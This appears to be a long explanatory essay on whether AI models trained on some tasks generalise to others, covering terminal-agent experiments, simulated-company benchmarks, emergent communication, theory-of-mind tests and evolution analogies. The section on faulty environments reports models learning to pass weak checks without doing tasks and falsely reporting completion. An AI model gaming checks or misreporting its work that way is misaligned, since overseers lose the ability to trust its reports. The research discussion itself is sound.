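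Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, got a more encouraging result with fewer kinds of task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a terminal, typing commands and reading the computer's output. After the model imitated 78,000 worked examples, they trained versions of it by reinforcement learning on tasks from eight, six, four or two domains, then tested each version on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight. The two-domain version trained only on debugging and systems tasks.

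| Training (tasks solved, %) | All tasks | Debugging | Systems | Data | Numerical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 32.3 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 45.5 | 21.9 |
| Then 2 domains | 49.2 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 46.9 |
| Then 4 domains | 53.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 |
| Then 6 domains | 55.2 | 58.7 | 61.9 | 50.8 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| Then 8 domains | 53.9 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 40.6 |

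Training on two domains produced almost four fifths of the gain from training on eight. The two-domain model improved at least as much in the six domains it hadn't trained on (17 points on average) as in the two it had (14 points). Some domains have only about 30 test tasks, so the scores for individual domains are noisy. The overall scores have a standard error of about 3 points, which makes the results for four, six and eight domains indistinguishable. The lower score for two domains might be real, but that model also trained on fewer environments, about 800 out of 3,500, so the drop can't be attributed to lack of variety alone.

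The distance between tasks may explain why training on one kind of work spread to others in this experiment but not in DeepSeek's. All eight domains here use the same terminal, and a model that has learned to read error messages carefully while debugging can do the same with data files. DeepSeek's outside tests required the model to use unfamiliar tools, often on behalf of a simulated customer, which is further from programming than debugging is from data processing.

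Results on outside tests show the same pattern. In the final version of Yao and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning raised the average score across four public sets of terminal tasks from 12.5% to 19.4%. This gain of about 7 points was smaller than the gain of more than 20 points on held-out tasks from the training collection. The outside tasks were harder, which also makes a large gain in points less likely.

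*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, proposes that a single environment might produce general capabilities if it is rich enough. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of 14 types, and trained the open model GLM 4.6 in it. They report that the gains extended beyond the simulated company. Their employer, Surge AI, sells such environments.

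### When more environments make a model worse

Training in an environment reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, which isn't always completing the task. Yao and colleagues examined TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 terminal environments, and found that over 60% had at least one fault, such as a check that accepted wrong solutions or an instruction that didn't match the check. A model trained in such faulty environments can learn to pass the check without completing the task.

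They discarded the faulty environments, along with any that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two tries, and kept about 3,500. They then compared training on these with training on the full collection, using models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The smaller set produced gains that were 106% larger on average on one outside benchmark and 30% larger on a harder one. For example, if the full collection raised a model's score from 20% to 25%, a gain 106% larger would raise it from 20% to about 30%.

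In an earlier experiment with a different collection, the team gave partial credit for passing some of the checks. A model that had imitated only a narrow range of examples improved on its training tasks but got worse on outside ones, apparently because it learned to pass a few checks and then report that it had finished. With the same rewards, a model that had first imitated a wider range of examples improved on the outside tasks. Yao and colleagues think it was less likely to take the shortcut because it could do the tasks.

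*RLVE*'s finding that more environments are better holds for environments where a program can check answers exactly. Adding environments with faulty checks may make training worse.

### Skills and the habits that combine them

Yao and colleagues suggest why practice at debugging might help with security. They distinguish skills, such as running a test suite or installing a package, from behaviours that span many steps, such as looking around before acting or giving up on an approach that keeps failing. They propose that a model gets its skills from pretraining and imitation, and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches the behaviours. Behaviours aren't specific to a domain, so they carry over to new ones, but they are useful only where the model already has the skills to combine.

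GPT-5.4 recorded which of 60 skills appeared in the model's work on 589 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that appeared together before training still did afterwards (a correlation of 0.83), but which tasks used similar skills changed a lot (0.27). A simple statistical model predicted success better from behaviour than from skills. Given one solved and one unsolved task, it identified the solved one 74% of the time from behaviour and about 55% of the time from skills, where guessing would give 50%.

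This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the record shows only whether a skill appeared. It would be the same if training had taught the model to install packages correctly instead of clumsily. The team's experiment with rewarding behaviours directly is more convincing. The two behaviours that best predicted success were checking the result before finishing and not repeating the same command. Rewarding checks made the model check more often but didn't help it solve more tasks, while penalising repetition did improve its score. Checking was therefore correlated with success but didn't cause it, and the same could be true of the case analysis that Liu and colleagues counted in poker games and maths solutions.

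*From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports a cleaner test of the same idea. The researchers started with a model that had learned some operations separately, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. One combination might be reversing a word and then removing its vowels. The model learned to combine operations, including pairs it hadn't practised and sequences of more than two. This ability also transferred to a different task without practice at combinations there, but only if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training it to predict the next token of the same data produced neither result.

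The imitation stage in Yao and colleagues' experiments shows the same dependence. They trained two copies of the model on 13,600 worked examples each, one set from a narrow range of sources and the other from a wide range. The copies scored about the same at first, but after identical reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the wider range was well ahead. Testing them only before reinforcement learning would have missed the benefit of the extra variety.

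According to shashikant86's summary in *RLM Code*, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argued in a July 2026 article that developers can also get this kind of generalisation from the harness, instead of training a larger model on more and longer tasks. The harness is the ordinary software around a model that decides what the model sees, splits up the work and stores intermediate results. For example, a model trained on 20-page contracts may do badly on a 400-page one by itself, because it can't reliably repeat a familiar operation twenty times and combine the answers. A harness can divide the contract into twenty parts, so the model only handles inputs like those it trained on. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, lists among Zhang's claims that this works on inputs 8 to 32 times longer than those in training.

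This kind of harness turns far transfer into near transfer. It works when people or the model can find a way to divide the task, which is easier for a long contract than for a company's strategy. It might also do harm if the harness treats two tasks alike when their parts need to be combined differently. Braintrust looked for this negative transfer and couldn't show it. The one result that seemed to fit moved by about 0.4 when the tester changed only the random seed, so any of these comparisons that rest on a single training run may be unreliable.

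### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model plays unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%.

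Models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but the scores don't show which part of their training made the difference. In those eight months the companies could have changed their models' size, training text, environments or length of reinforcement learning, and they publish few details. They may also have built practice games in the style of the public examples, in which case some of the rise is near transfer. Some of the rise may also have come from outside training. The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so 30 points depended on the software around the model.

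### Whether developers need an environment for every job

AI companies spend heavily on environments that imitate particular jobs. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this market for an Epoch AI newsletter. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like the office messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Demand is growing fastest for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

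In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the interview podcast host Patel (2025) took this spending as a sign that models generalise poorly, since people don't rehearse every program they might use before they start a job. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, there is no point in training them in advance to use Excel, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence isn't close.

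The purchases are weaker evidence than this suggests. A company might buy an Excel environment even if its model could learn Excel unaided, because it can train the model once and run millions of copies, none of which then has to learn while working for a customer. Employers send capable people on courses for the same reason. Practising a task directly is also usually more efficient than practising something else, so a sensible developer would buy environments for common jobs however well its model generalised. Evidence that training on one office program doesn't help a model use another would support Patel. DeepSeek's failed transfer from code and search to other tools is roughly that kind of evidence, but the terminal experiments are evidence against Patel's view.

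Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argue that models trained by reinforcement learning generalise poorly because they are trained in too few environments. They expect training in thousands of varied environments to make separate training for each task largely unnecessary, as GPT-3's broad training did for language tasks. The three founded Mechanize, which builds environments, so they have an interest in this being true.

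Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of the amount of task time on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes per problem, a person working without a break would take about six years to do them all. Using a thousand times as much computing power, which would bring reinforcement learning up to the cost of pretraining a leading model, would require roughly 6,000 years of such tasks, which they round up to 10,000. If each task took a person eight hours, 10,000 years would be about 11 million tasks. At the prices Barber and Denain report, those would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion.

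Barnett and colleagues propose drawing training tasks from existing software. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and writes a new one that should behave identically, so a computer can grade the result by comparing the two. This is large-scale training on a non-target task, since few people need a second version of, for example, an old encryption tool. The training is meant to teach the model to read carefully, recover from mistakes and persist through weeks of work. Barnett and colleagues doubt that it would lead to full automation, because a model could become an excellent programmer this way and still be a poor manager.

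The comparison with GPT-3 is also imperfect because web text already contained many of GPT-3's target tasks. A thousand environments would have the same effect only if they also contained parts of most jobs, and environments that copy existing software include little hiring or negotiation. *RLVE*'s gains up to 256 environments support the idea that training on more environments improves generalization, but its held-out environments came from the same family of checkable problems as the training environments.

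In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that better environments are unlikely to produce faster-than-trend progress. He was answering people who thought that environments had so far been very poor and that good ones would soon bring a sudden jump. If laboratories have been improving their environments all along, past progress already includes the benefit, and continued improvement is part of what keeps the trend going. The faults in TMax show how much small open models can gain from better environments, but they are weaker evidence about the leading companies, which have had more money to spend on checking their environments.

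Greenblatt could be right about the pace even if Barnett and colleagues are right about where it leads. Barnett and colleagues' disagreement with Patel bears on transfer, and an experiment could settle much of it. A developer could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 office programs, with the same total amount of practice, and then measure how much practice each copy needed to master a program none of them had seen. If the practice needed fell towards zero as the number of training programs grew, developers would no longer have to buy an environment for every job, but if it levelled off, they would have to keep buying them. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, so sellers have some idea of the answer for particular subjects. Nobody has published measurements of how the practice needed changes with the number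 of training programs.

### A simulated company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates part of the job of running a company, which Ngo thought nobody could simulate. The model runs NovaMind, a fictional software firm that starts with $1 million and no customers, for 500 simulated days. The model's score is the company's cash at the end, and the game stops if the company goes bankrupt.

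The model writes programs that use 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, adds computing capacity and negotiates with large customers. It has to infer the tastes and budgets of 26 customer groups from cancellations, complaints and simulated social media posts. Feedback comes late, since research takes days or weeks and a bad decision may show up only when subscribers leave. Conditions also change as competitors raise customers' expectations. Competitors copy broad improvements to the product faster than improvements aimed at one group.

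In most of their attempts to reach day 500, most models went bankrupt or finished with less money than they started with. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended above $1 million in their best of three runs, and none did so consistently. Every model did worse than a simple fixed-rule program that used no language model.

The models failed mostly because they had trouble keeping a strategy coherent as conditions changed, not because they lacked individual skills. They usually wrote valid database queries, and the best of them wrote programs to forecast cancellations and future cash. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and built up more customers than Claude Fable 5, but then became passive and dropped to zero customers partway through a run. Claude Fable 5 kept its smaller customer base and kept adjusting until late in the simulation. This resembles Yao and colleagues'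 distinction between single steps and behaviour across many steps, and suggests that training in other long environments might help.

The rule-based program's win might mean that broadly trained models still lacked something basic to running a business in mid-2026. It might instead mean that NovaMind is much easier than running a real business, which no fixed set of rules could do for long. Whoever writes the rules can also build in knowledge of the market that the models have to infer from noisy data. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores describe only the models available in mid-2026.

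The simulation weakens Ngo's premise a little, because a developer could now train a model on NovaMind for as many simulated years as it liked. But the benchmark reduces product quality to a number, and none of its eight tool categories covers hiring, which was one of Ngo's main examples. A model trained there would get very good at running NovaMind, and might learn habits that would fail in real markets, much as the seekers learned to ride boxes. Chen and colleagues' simulator is more useful for testing premise 4 if developers keep it out of training. They could then train one copy of a model on many unrelated long tasks, leave another unchanged, and see which kept NovaMind in business.

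## Communication and social reasoning as by-products of training

Ngo counts communication and theory of mind among the most important general skills. Running a company, for example, involves persuading investors, bargaining with suppliers and guessing what a competitor knows. Agents might develop both skills without being taught either one directly if they have to predict, persuade or coordinate with others to earn reward.

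### The social arms race

Some skills, such as finding water, are barely worth improving once a person can do them reliably. Skills for competing with other people remain worth improving because rivals improve too. If you can guess where a rival will look for food, you have an advantage until the rival learns to mislead you, and then you benefit from recognising deception. According to the social arms race hypothesis, this escalation gave humans their social intelligence. In the version Ngo mentions, people needed that intelligence before they could pass on culture on a large scale.

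If the hypothesis is right, a machine that trains alone might never acquire these skills. Ngo thinks developers could recreate the race in artificial environments. Self-play has the right structure, and it produced an arms race between OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. But those agents never needed language, and an agent can barricade a shelter without representing what the seekers believe. Competition produces the skills that make winning easiest, which may not include language or theory of mind.

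### How two networks invent a code

Researchers can make communication the only way to win. In a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, two networks have to cooperate:

1. The speaker sees an object, such as a red triangle.
2. The speaker sends a short string of symbols, such as 17-4-88, which mean nothing at the start.
3. The listener, which sees only the symbols, picks an object from a set of candidates.
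4. Training adjusts both networks to make the right choice more likely next time.

At first the listener guesses. But if the speaker happens to send symbol 17 slightly more often for red things, the listener can use this, and training strengthens the association between symbol and color in both agents until they share a code.

However, the code may not be compositional, as human languages are. Anyone who understands "red circle" and "blue triangle" can also understand "blue circle", because the words keep their meanings in new combinations. Compositionality is a simple case of the abstraction that Ngo hoped broad training would produce.

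In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested whether codes invented by neural networks can describe new combinations of attributes. The listener network had to name all of an object's attributes instead of picking from a set. The team trained the networks on 90% of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. When there were enough possible objects, the networks communicated almost perfectly about the unseen combinations. The effect remained when the team kept the number of training examples fixed, so it was due to the variety of the examples.

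However, the codes that handled new combinations best were no more compositional than the others. The team used three measures of compositionality in 141 versions of the game and found a significant correlation with handling new combinations in only four. At their 1% threshold, chance alone would produce about that many.

In one of the more orderly codes, the objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and the messages had three symbols. From the third symbol alone, the listener could identify the first attribute 89% of the time, and from the second symbol alone, it could identify the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol meant almost nothing by itself but resolved the ambiguous cases for both attributes. A person would find this code awkward to learn, but training did not reward the two networks for making it more regular.

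New listeners that the researchers trained to understand an existing speaker did learn a code faster, and cope better with new combinations, when the code was more compositional. This advantage may depend on the task, since *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) reports cases in which listeners learned non-compositional codes just as fast or faster. A pair of agents that talk only to each other may therefore never develop anything like grammar.

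### From invented codes to human languages

Practice at signalling could still help a network learn a human language. In *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020) trained speaker and listener networks on a signalling game with photographs. They then reused a listener as the part of a translation system that processes the original sentence, and a speaker as the part that produces the translation. With 500 example sentences, the full system scored 8.4 out of 100 on English to German, compared with 4.3 for the same network without training on the game.

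The game alone produced only about half of that gain, raising the score to 6.5. The rest came from an extra layer and a penalty that kept the network close to its pretrained state. A translation system that scores 8 is close to useless. With 29,000 examples, the full system still led 25.9 to 20.4, but it also included the extra layer and the penalty.

It isn't clear what the networks learned from the game. If they had learned something about the visible world, the game should have helped more with translating photo captions than debates in the European Parliament. Li and colleagues found no such difference.

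In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) kept only the players' messages. They trained a new network to predict these messages, then trained it on 2 million tokens of a human language. Pretraining on 2 million tokens of messages reduced perplexity by an average of 24.6% across ten human languages, a larger reduction than from the same amount of Spanish. This advantage disappeared with more pretraining data. Increasing the messages to 30 million tokens reduced perplexity by only another 2.4%, while the same increase in Spanish reduced it by 23.8%.

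They also altered the messages to find out what mattered, using 15 million tokens of each version:

| First training material | Perplexity on Romanian | Perplexity on Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Invented code | 198 | 375 |
| The same code, with each message's symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |

Messages from an untrained speaker made the network worse, so the game put something useful into the code. But 80–90% of the benefit remained after shuffling, which destroys word order, so most of it must have come from how often symbols occurred and which ones occurred together. The speaker was also a poor starting point for learning a language. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned it on Romanian, its perplexity was 655, worse than the 553 of a new network of the same type that had trained on the speaker's messages. If the speaker had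 acquired a general skill at communicating, one would expect it to do better than the new network.

Later tests were less favourable. *XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) compared codes from several games with human languages and with artificial sequences of brackets. Pretraining on almost any of the codes was better than no pretraining, but every human language did better, and most of the codes were about as useful as brackets. Pretraining on the code from Yao and colleagues led to worse English-to-French translation than no pretraining in two of three set-ups, although unstable training may explain the worst result.

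In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), Boldt and Mortensen adjusted the game's settings over hundreds of trials to find codes that transferred better. The best codes used a vocabulary of up to about 10,000 symbols, far more than most earlier games allowed. They transferred better than Hindi, the least useful human language in the comparison, but much worse than the others. The search chose settings by how much each code helped with Danish, so human language had some influence on the result.

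Signalling games can also supplement training on text. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (Downey, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used one to fine-tune a model that had already learned from text in many languages, and its translations improved in all four languages studied. Like every language model that plays social games, this one could use the language it had already learned instead of having to invent one.

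### Testing for theory of mind

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it? The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Children usually start to get this right between the ages of four and six. Harder versions involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

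In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes the subsequent claim that this ability had emerged spontaneously, since nobody had designed or trained the models for it. Learning to predict text could plausibly have this effect, because keeping track of what a character in a detective novel has found out helps to predict what that character will say next.

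Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied that small changes to Kosinski's stories made the models fail. One change makes a mislabeled container transparent. If a box labeled "crayons" holds buttons, someone who sees only the closed box will expect crayons, but if the box is transparent, they can see the buttons. Models often still answered as if the person believed the label. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, traced many of these errors to a failure to make the commonsense inference that a person who sees a transparent container can tell what's in it. A model might therefore fail the altered test because it doesn't make this inference, even if it can reason about beliefs.

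*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dilemma that Kosinski posed. Either theory-of-mind tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the tests are invalid and psychologists should reconsider what they have measured in people. But a test can be valid for one kind of learner and not another. A language model has probably read the Sally and Anne story hundreds of times, so it may be able to answer from memory, unlike four-year-olds, who haven't read any psychology papers.

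Later models did better on the standard tests, but this problem remained. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief questions and beat them at recognising irony, and notes that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the questions. It also cites cases where GPT-4 and other large models failed on reworded versions of a nested Sally and Anne story.

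In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found that models trained to reason at length performed consistently better when the stories and prompts were altered. The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and doubt that they reason about minds in a new way. This would still be a kind of transfer, because such models get much of their reasoning practice from maths and programming. However, the models may also differ from others in ways besides their reasoning training.

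*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes an evaluation of 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, that found large differences between models and persistent weaknesses in particular areas. Developers have released stronger models since then.

### Practising belief tests

If social reasoning is a general skill, practice on some tests about what others believe should help with other such tests. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three collections of these questions, separately and in every combination. They used 900 examples from each collection and kept a fourth, OpenToM, for testing.

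| Belief test | Untrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM (conversations that people join and leave) | 27.0% | 91.5% (trained on FANToM) |
| HiToM (nested beliefs) | 44.4% | 82.9% (trained on HiToM) |
| ExploreToM (deliberately tricky stories) | 57.5% | 85.1% (trained on ExploreToM) |
| OpenToM (held out) | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% (all seven combinations) |

The model improved greatly on the tasks it practised but hardly at all on the held-out test. Training on all three collections together left it at 59.4% on that test, so the extra variety didn't help either. The new skill also didn't transfer to a different question about the same kind of conversation. After training on FANToM, the model scored 40.9% when asked to list everyone who knew a certain fact, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

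The model had probably learned instead to use a pattern in the HiToM stories, which a computer program writes from templates, to predict the answers to deeply nested questions. For example, the answer might often be the first place anyone put the object. Before training, the model did better on questions about simple beliefs than on nested ones, as people do. After training on questions with one to three levels of belief, it scored 73% on one level, 78% on two, 87% on three and 94% on four, which it had never been trained on. A model that worked through who believes what should do worst on the longest chains. In another run, training only on four-level questions cut the score on one-level questions from 66% to 35%.

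This counts against the idea that any social practice produces general social skill, but the evidence comes from one small model and at most 2,700 examples. Three collections are also far fewer than the thousands of tasks models needed in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. A larger model with a wider range of stories might do better.

### Bargaining and bluffing

A fixed trick is less likely to work in a game because the opponent can respond. In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen models by self-play on three games played in ordinary language. In Don't Say It, each player tries to get the other to say a secret word. In Negotiation, the players trade five resources that they value differently. In Two Dollar, they divide a sum of money while following hidden instructions.

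In Negotiation, self-play soon stopped making the 4-billion-parameter model a stronger player. The model learned to play longer games and earn more reward, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all its games against itself had started to end the same way, which left it with almost nothing to learn from.

The DEPT method keeps a short-term and a long-term average of game results. When the two averages agree and most games end the same way, it scores common outcomes lower and rare ones higher. Suppose most games are draws, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the short-term average has ranged from −0.5 to 0.3 during training. At full strength, the method subtracts the highest past average from the value of a draw and the lowest from the value of any rarer outcome. A draw then scores 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 and a rare win scores 1 −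 (−0.5) = 1.5, which encourages the model to try something new.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The game figures are win rates against other companies' models. "Ordinary self-play" means SPIRAL, the method Liu and colleagues used for poker and tic-tac-toe.

| Test (%) | Untrained | Ordinary self-play | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It | 3.4 | 45.9 | 56.7 |
| – harder version, not practised | 0.4 | 18.0 | 22.9 |
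| Negotiation | 1.0 | 16.8 | 32.4 |
| – harder version, not practised | 0.1 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Two Dollar | 1.6 | 27.7 | 34.1 |
| – harder version, not practised | 3.8 | 24.0 | 30.5 |
| Average of eight maths, science and general tests | 31.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |

The untrained model rarely won, perhaps because it often failed to make valid moves, so the comparison between the two training methods is more informative. In Negotiation, DEPT's lead shrank from 15.5 points to 2.8 when the rules changed, which suggests that much of the extra skill was specific to the practised version. In Two Dollar, the whole lead remained. These results show near transfer, since the harder versions are variants of the same games.

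The gain on the eight general tests is real far transfer, but it may have little to do with social skill. Wang and colleagues attribute it to better play. Yet when they trained the same model with another method, GRPO, it won about as many games overall as with ordinary self-play but scored only 30.4% on the general tests, slightly less than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported a larger gain of 10.5 points on the same eight tests from their three simpler games. The two teams' scores aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that conversation and persuasion teach more general reasoning than board games do.

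Social-deduction games, in which players try to identify a hidden traitor, depend more on what others know. Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a game based on *Among Us*, rewarding them for identifying the impostor and for sending messages that helped others do the same. The models already knew some English, so the game did not teach them to speak, but they learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence without any human examples. They won about twice as often as models trained by standard reinforcement learning.

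### Winning, passing and dealing with people

Success at a social game, a belief test or a real conversation is weak evidence that a model will do well at the other two. A model could win the game Don't Say It because its opponent repeats any unusual word it hears, and answer the Sally and Anne belief question from memory, yet still be very bad at telling an employee that their project is cancelled.

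Self-play improves a model's ability to win social games, but nobody has shown that playing these games raises scores on false-belief tests. High scores on those tests have come from text prediction and reasoning practice. Wang and colleagues tested their models on maths and science but not on false beliefs, although such a test would have been easy to add.

There is less evidence about dealing with people, and some reason to expect self-play to prepare a model poorly for it. The games that Wang and colleagues used are zero-sum, so one player's win is always the other's loss. In Negotiation, both players could profit from a trade because they value the resources differently, but the reward depends only on who ends up ahead. A purchasing manager who bargained only to come out ahead would soon lose suppliers.

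Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, provides the most direct evidence. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent purely by self-play on a version of the game without conversation. It played strongly against copies of itself but did badly in groups of agents that had learned from human games, because it followed different conventions about whom to cooperate with. In 2022, the same company's Cicero played 40 online games against people, with conversation, and scored more than twice the human average. Cicero combined self-play with a language model trained on messages from tens of thousands of human Diplomacy games, so its skill with people came partly from direct practice on the target task.

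## Where comparisons with human evolution, childhood and schooling fail

None of these experiments gave a machine anything like a person's range of skills through training on unrelated tasks alone. People are the only learners known to have that range, so researchers keep comparing machine training with the evolution, childhood and education that produced it. Each comparison fails at a different point.

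### Easy and hard paths to general intelligence

Evolution produced minds that can do algebra, although our distant ancestors didn't need algebra to survive. Whether machine training could do something similar depends on how many environments produce abilities they don't require. Many do under Ngo's easy-paths hypothesis, but very few do under the hard-paths hypothesis, even among environments made up of many separate tasks.

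An environment can fail to produce general intelligence in two ways. Narrow skill may work just as well there, as it does in chess. Or general intelligence would work better, but training can't reach it. Training improves a network in small steps, so if the early stages of a general ability bring no benefit, the network is likely to end up with a set of narrow tricks.

The ancestral environment produced mathematicians although nobody designed it to, but Ngo points out that a selection effect weakens the inference that general intelligence can't be very hard to produce. Any creature that wonders how easily general intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one in ten planets with complex animals or one in a billion. Human existence therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis.

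Philosophers dispute this step. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) shows that it depends on which rule one uses to reason about one's own existence. Under one such rule, the self-indication assumption, one's existence favours universes with more observers, and therefore favours easy paths.

Evidence from other animals suffers less from this problem, because people would be here to ask the question even if crows were not clever. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, notes that crows and their relatives reason impressively about physical objects, that whales and dolphins learn from one another, and that great apes have elements of theory of mind. No other species has all of these abilities to the extent that humans do. This suggests that evolution can produce each ability fairly easily but rarely combines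 them. Even so, crows and people share distant ancestors, and some trait they both inherited might be essential. Ngo's example is sexual selection, which a training environment for machines wouldn't have unless somebody added it.

Ngo also imagines giving an animal as many neurons as a person has, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years while its body stays the same and people stay away. A crocodile would probably get better at ambushes, but it hunts alone and can't hold a tool, so language and engineering wouldn't help it much. A parrot lives in groups and can already form words, but has only a beak and feet to build with. An elephant lives in groups and has a long childhood and a trunk, so it looks like the best candidate of the three. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should end up doing science.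 Ngo expects that most would only get better at what they already do.

Nobody can run this experiment, so its result is only a judgement about what seems likely. But it separates brain size from what the environment rewards, which the human case can't do. The closest equivalent in machine learning is enlarging a network without changing its training. Language models became more general when developers did this, and Ngo accepted GPT-3 as evidence that the environment matters less than he had thought.

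Text is an unusual training environment because people with general intelligence wrote it. Before language existed, speaking and listening were each useless without the other, so evolution had to produce both together. A language model starts with billions of pages in a fully developed language. Its success is therefore weak evidence that training in a simulated world without human writing would also produce general capabilities.

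### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI because it wasn't selecting for technology. A chimpanzee's number of offspring depends very little on the abilities that let humans do science or build on one another's discoveries, and evolution can't select for traits because they will help distant descendants. Human technology could therefore advance suddenly once those abilities began to matter. AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects it to improve more steadily.

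This supports Ngo's argument in one respect, since technology was a by-product of selection for something else. But that by-product took hundreds of millions of years to appear, and a developer who can train a model directly for useful work has little reason to copy such a roundabout process.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo questions whether aiming for culture would have helped evolution much. Culture may be nearly useless to animals that copy one another badly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes at the tenth copy on average. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, so a small improvement in copying doubles how long a skill lasts. Chimpanzees may have needed better memories and social skills before selection for culture could achieve anything. Ngo gives even odds that some simple change would make chimpanzees or other animals much better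 at building up a culture.

*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)...?* describes a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys' progress should be much smoother than that of human ancestors.

Ngo also doubts that developers can train directly for the abilities they want. They have no good measure of the ability to run a company, so they may train on tasks that are easy to score and seem to need intelligence, and hope that the skills carry over. He thinks this is roughly what happened with GPT-3. Such training resembles evolution because it doesn't directly reward the abilities the developer hopes for. Christiano's contrast therefore holds for work that is easy to measure, such as programming, and is weakest for the jobs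 that Ngo thought would need general skills.

### Shaping a learner and filling it with content

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to treating evolution as a kind of training. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he writes that when an animal of an ordinary species dies, everything it learned during its life is lost. The only lasting change from each generation is a slight shift in which genes are common. Evolution therefore shapes the animal, which then learns from its own experience.

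*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* makes a similar comparison with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the program's code, a lifetime of learning to its training, and an adult to the trained player. The engineers who write the code correspond to evolution. The genome's size supports this comparison. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. That is too little to store much knowledge of the world, even if all of it were devoted to the brain.

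Pope estimates how much learning this process wastes. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if human culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

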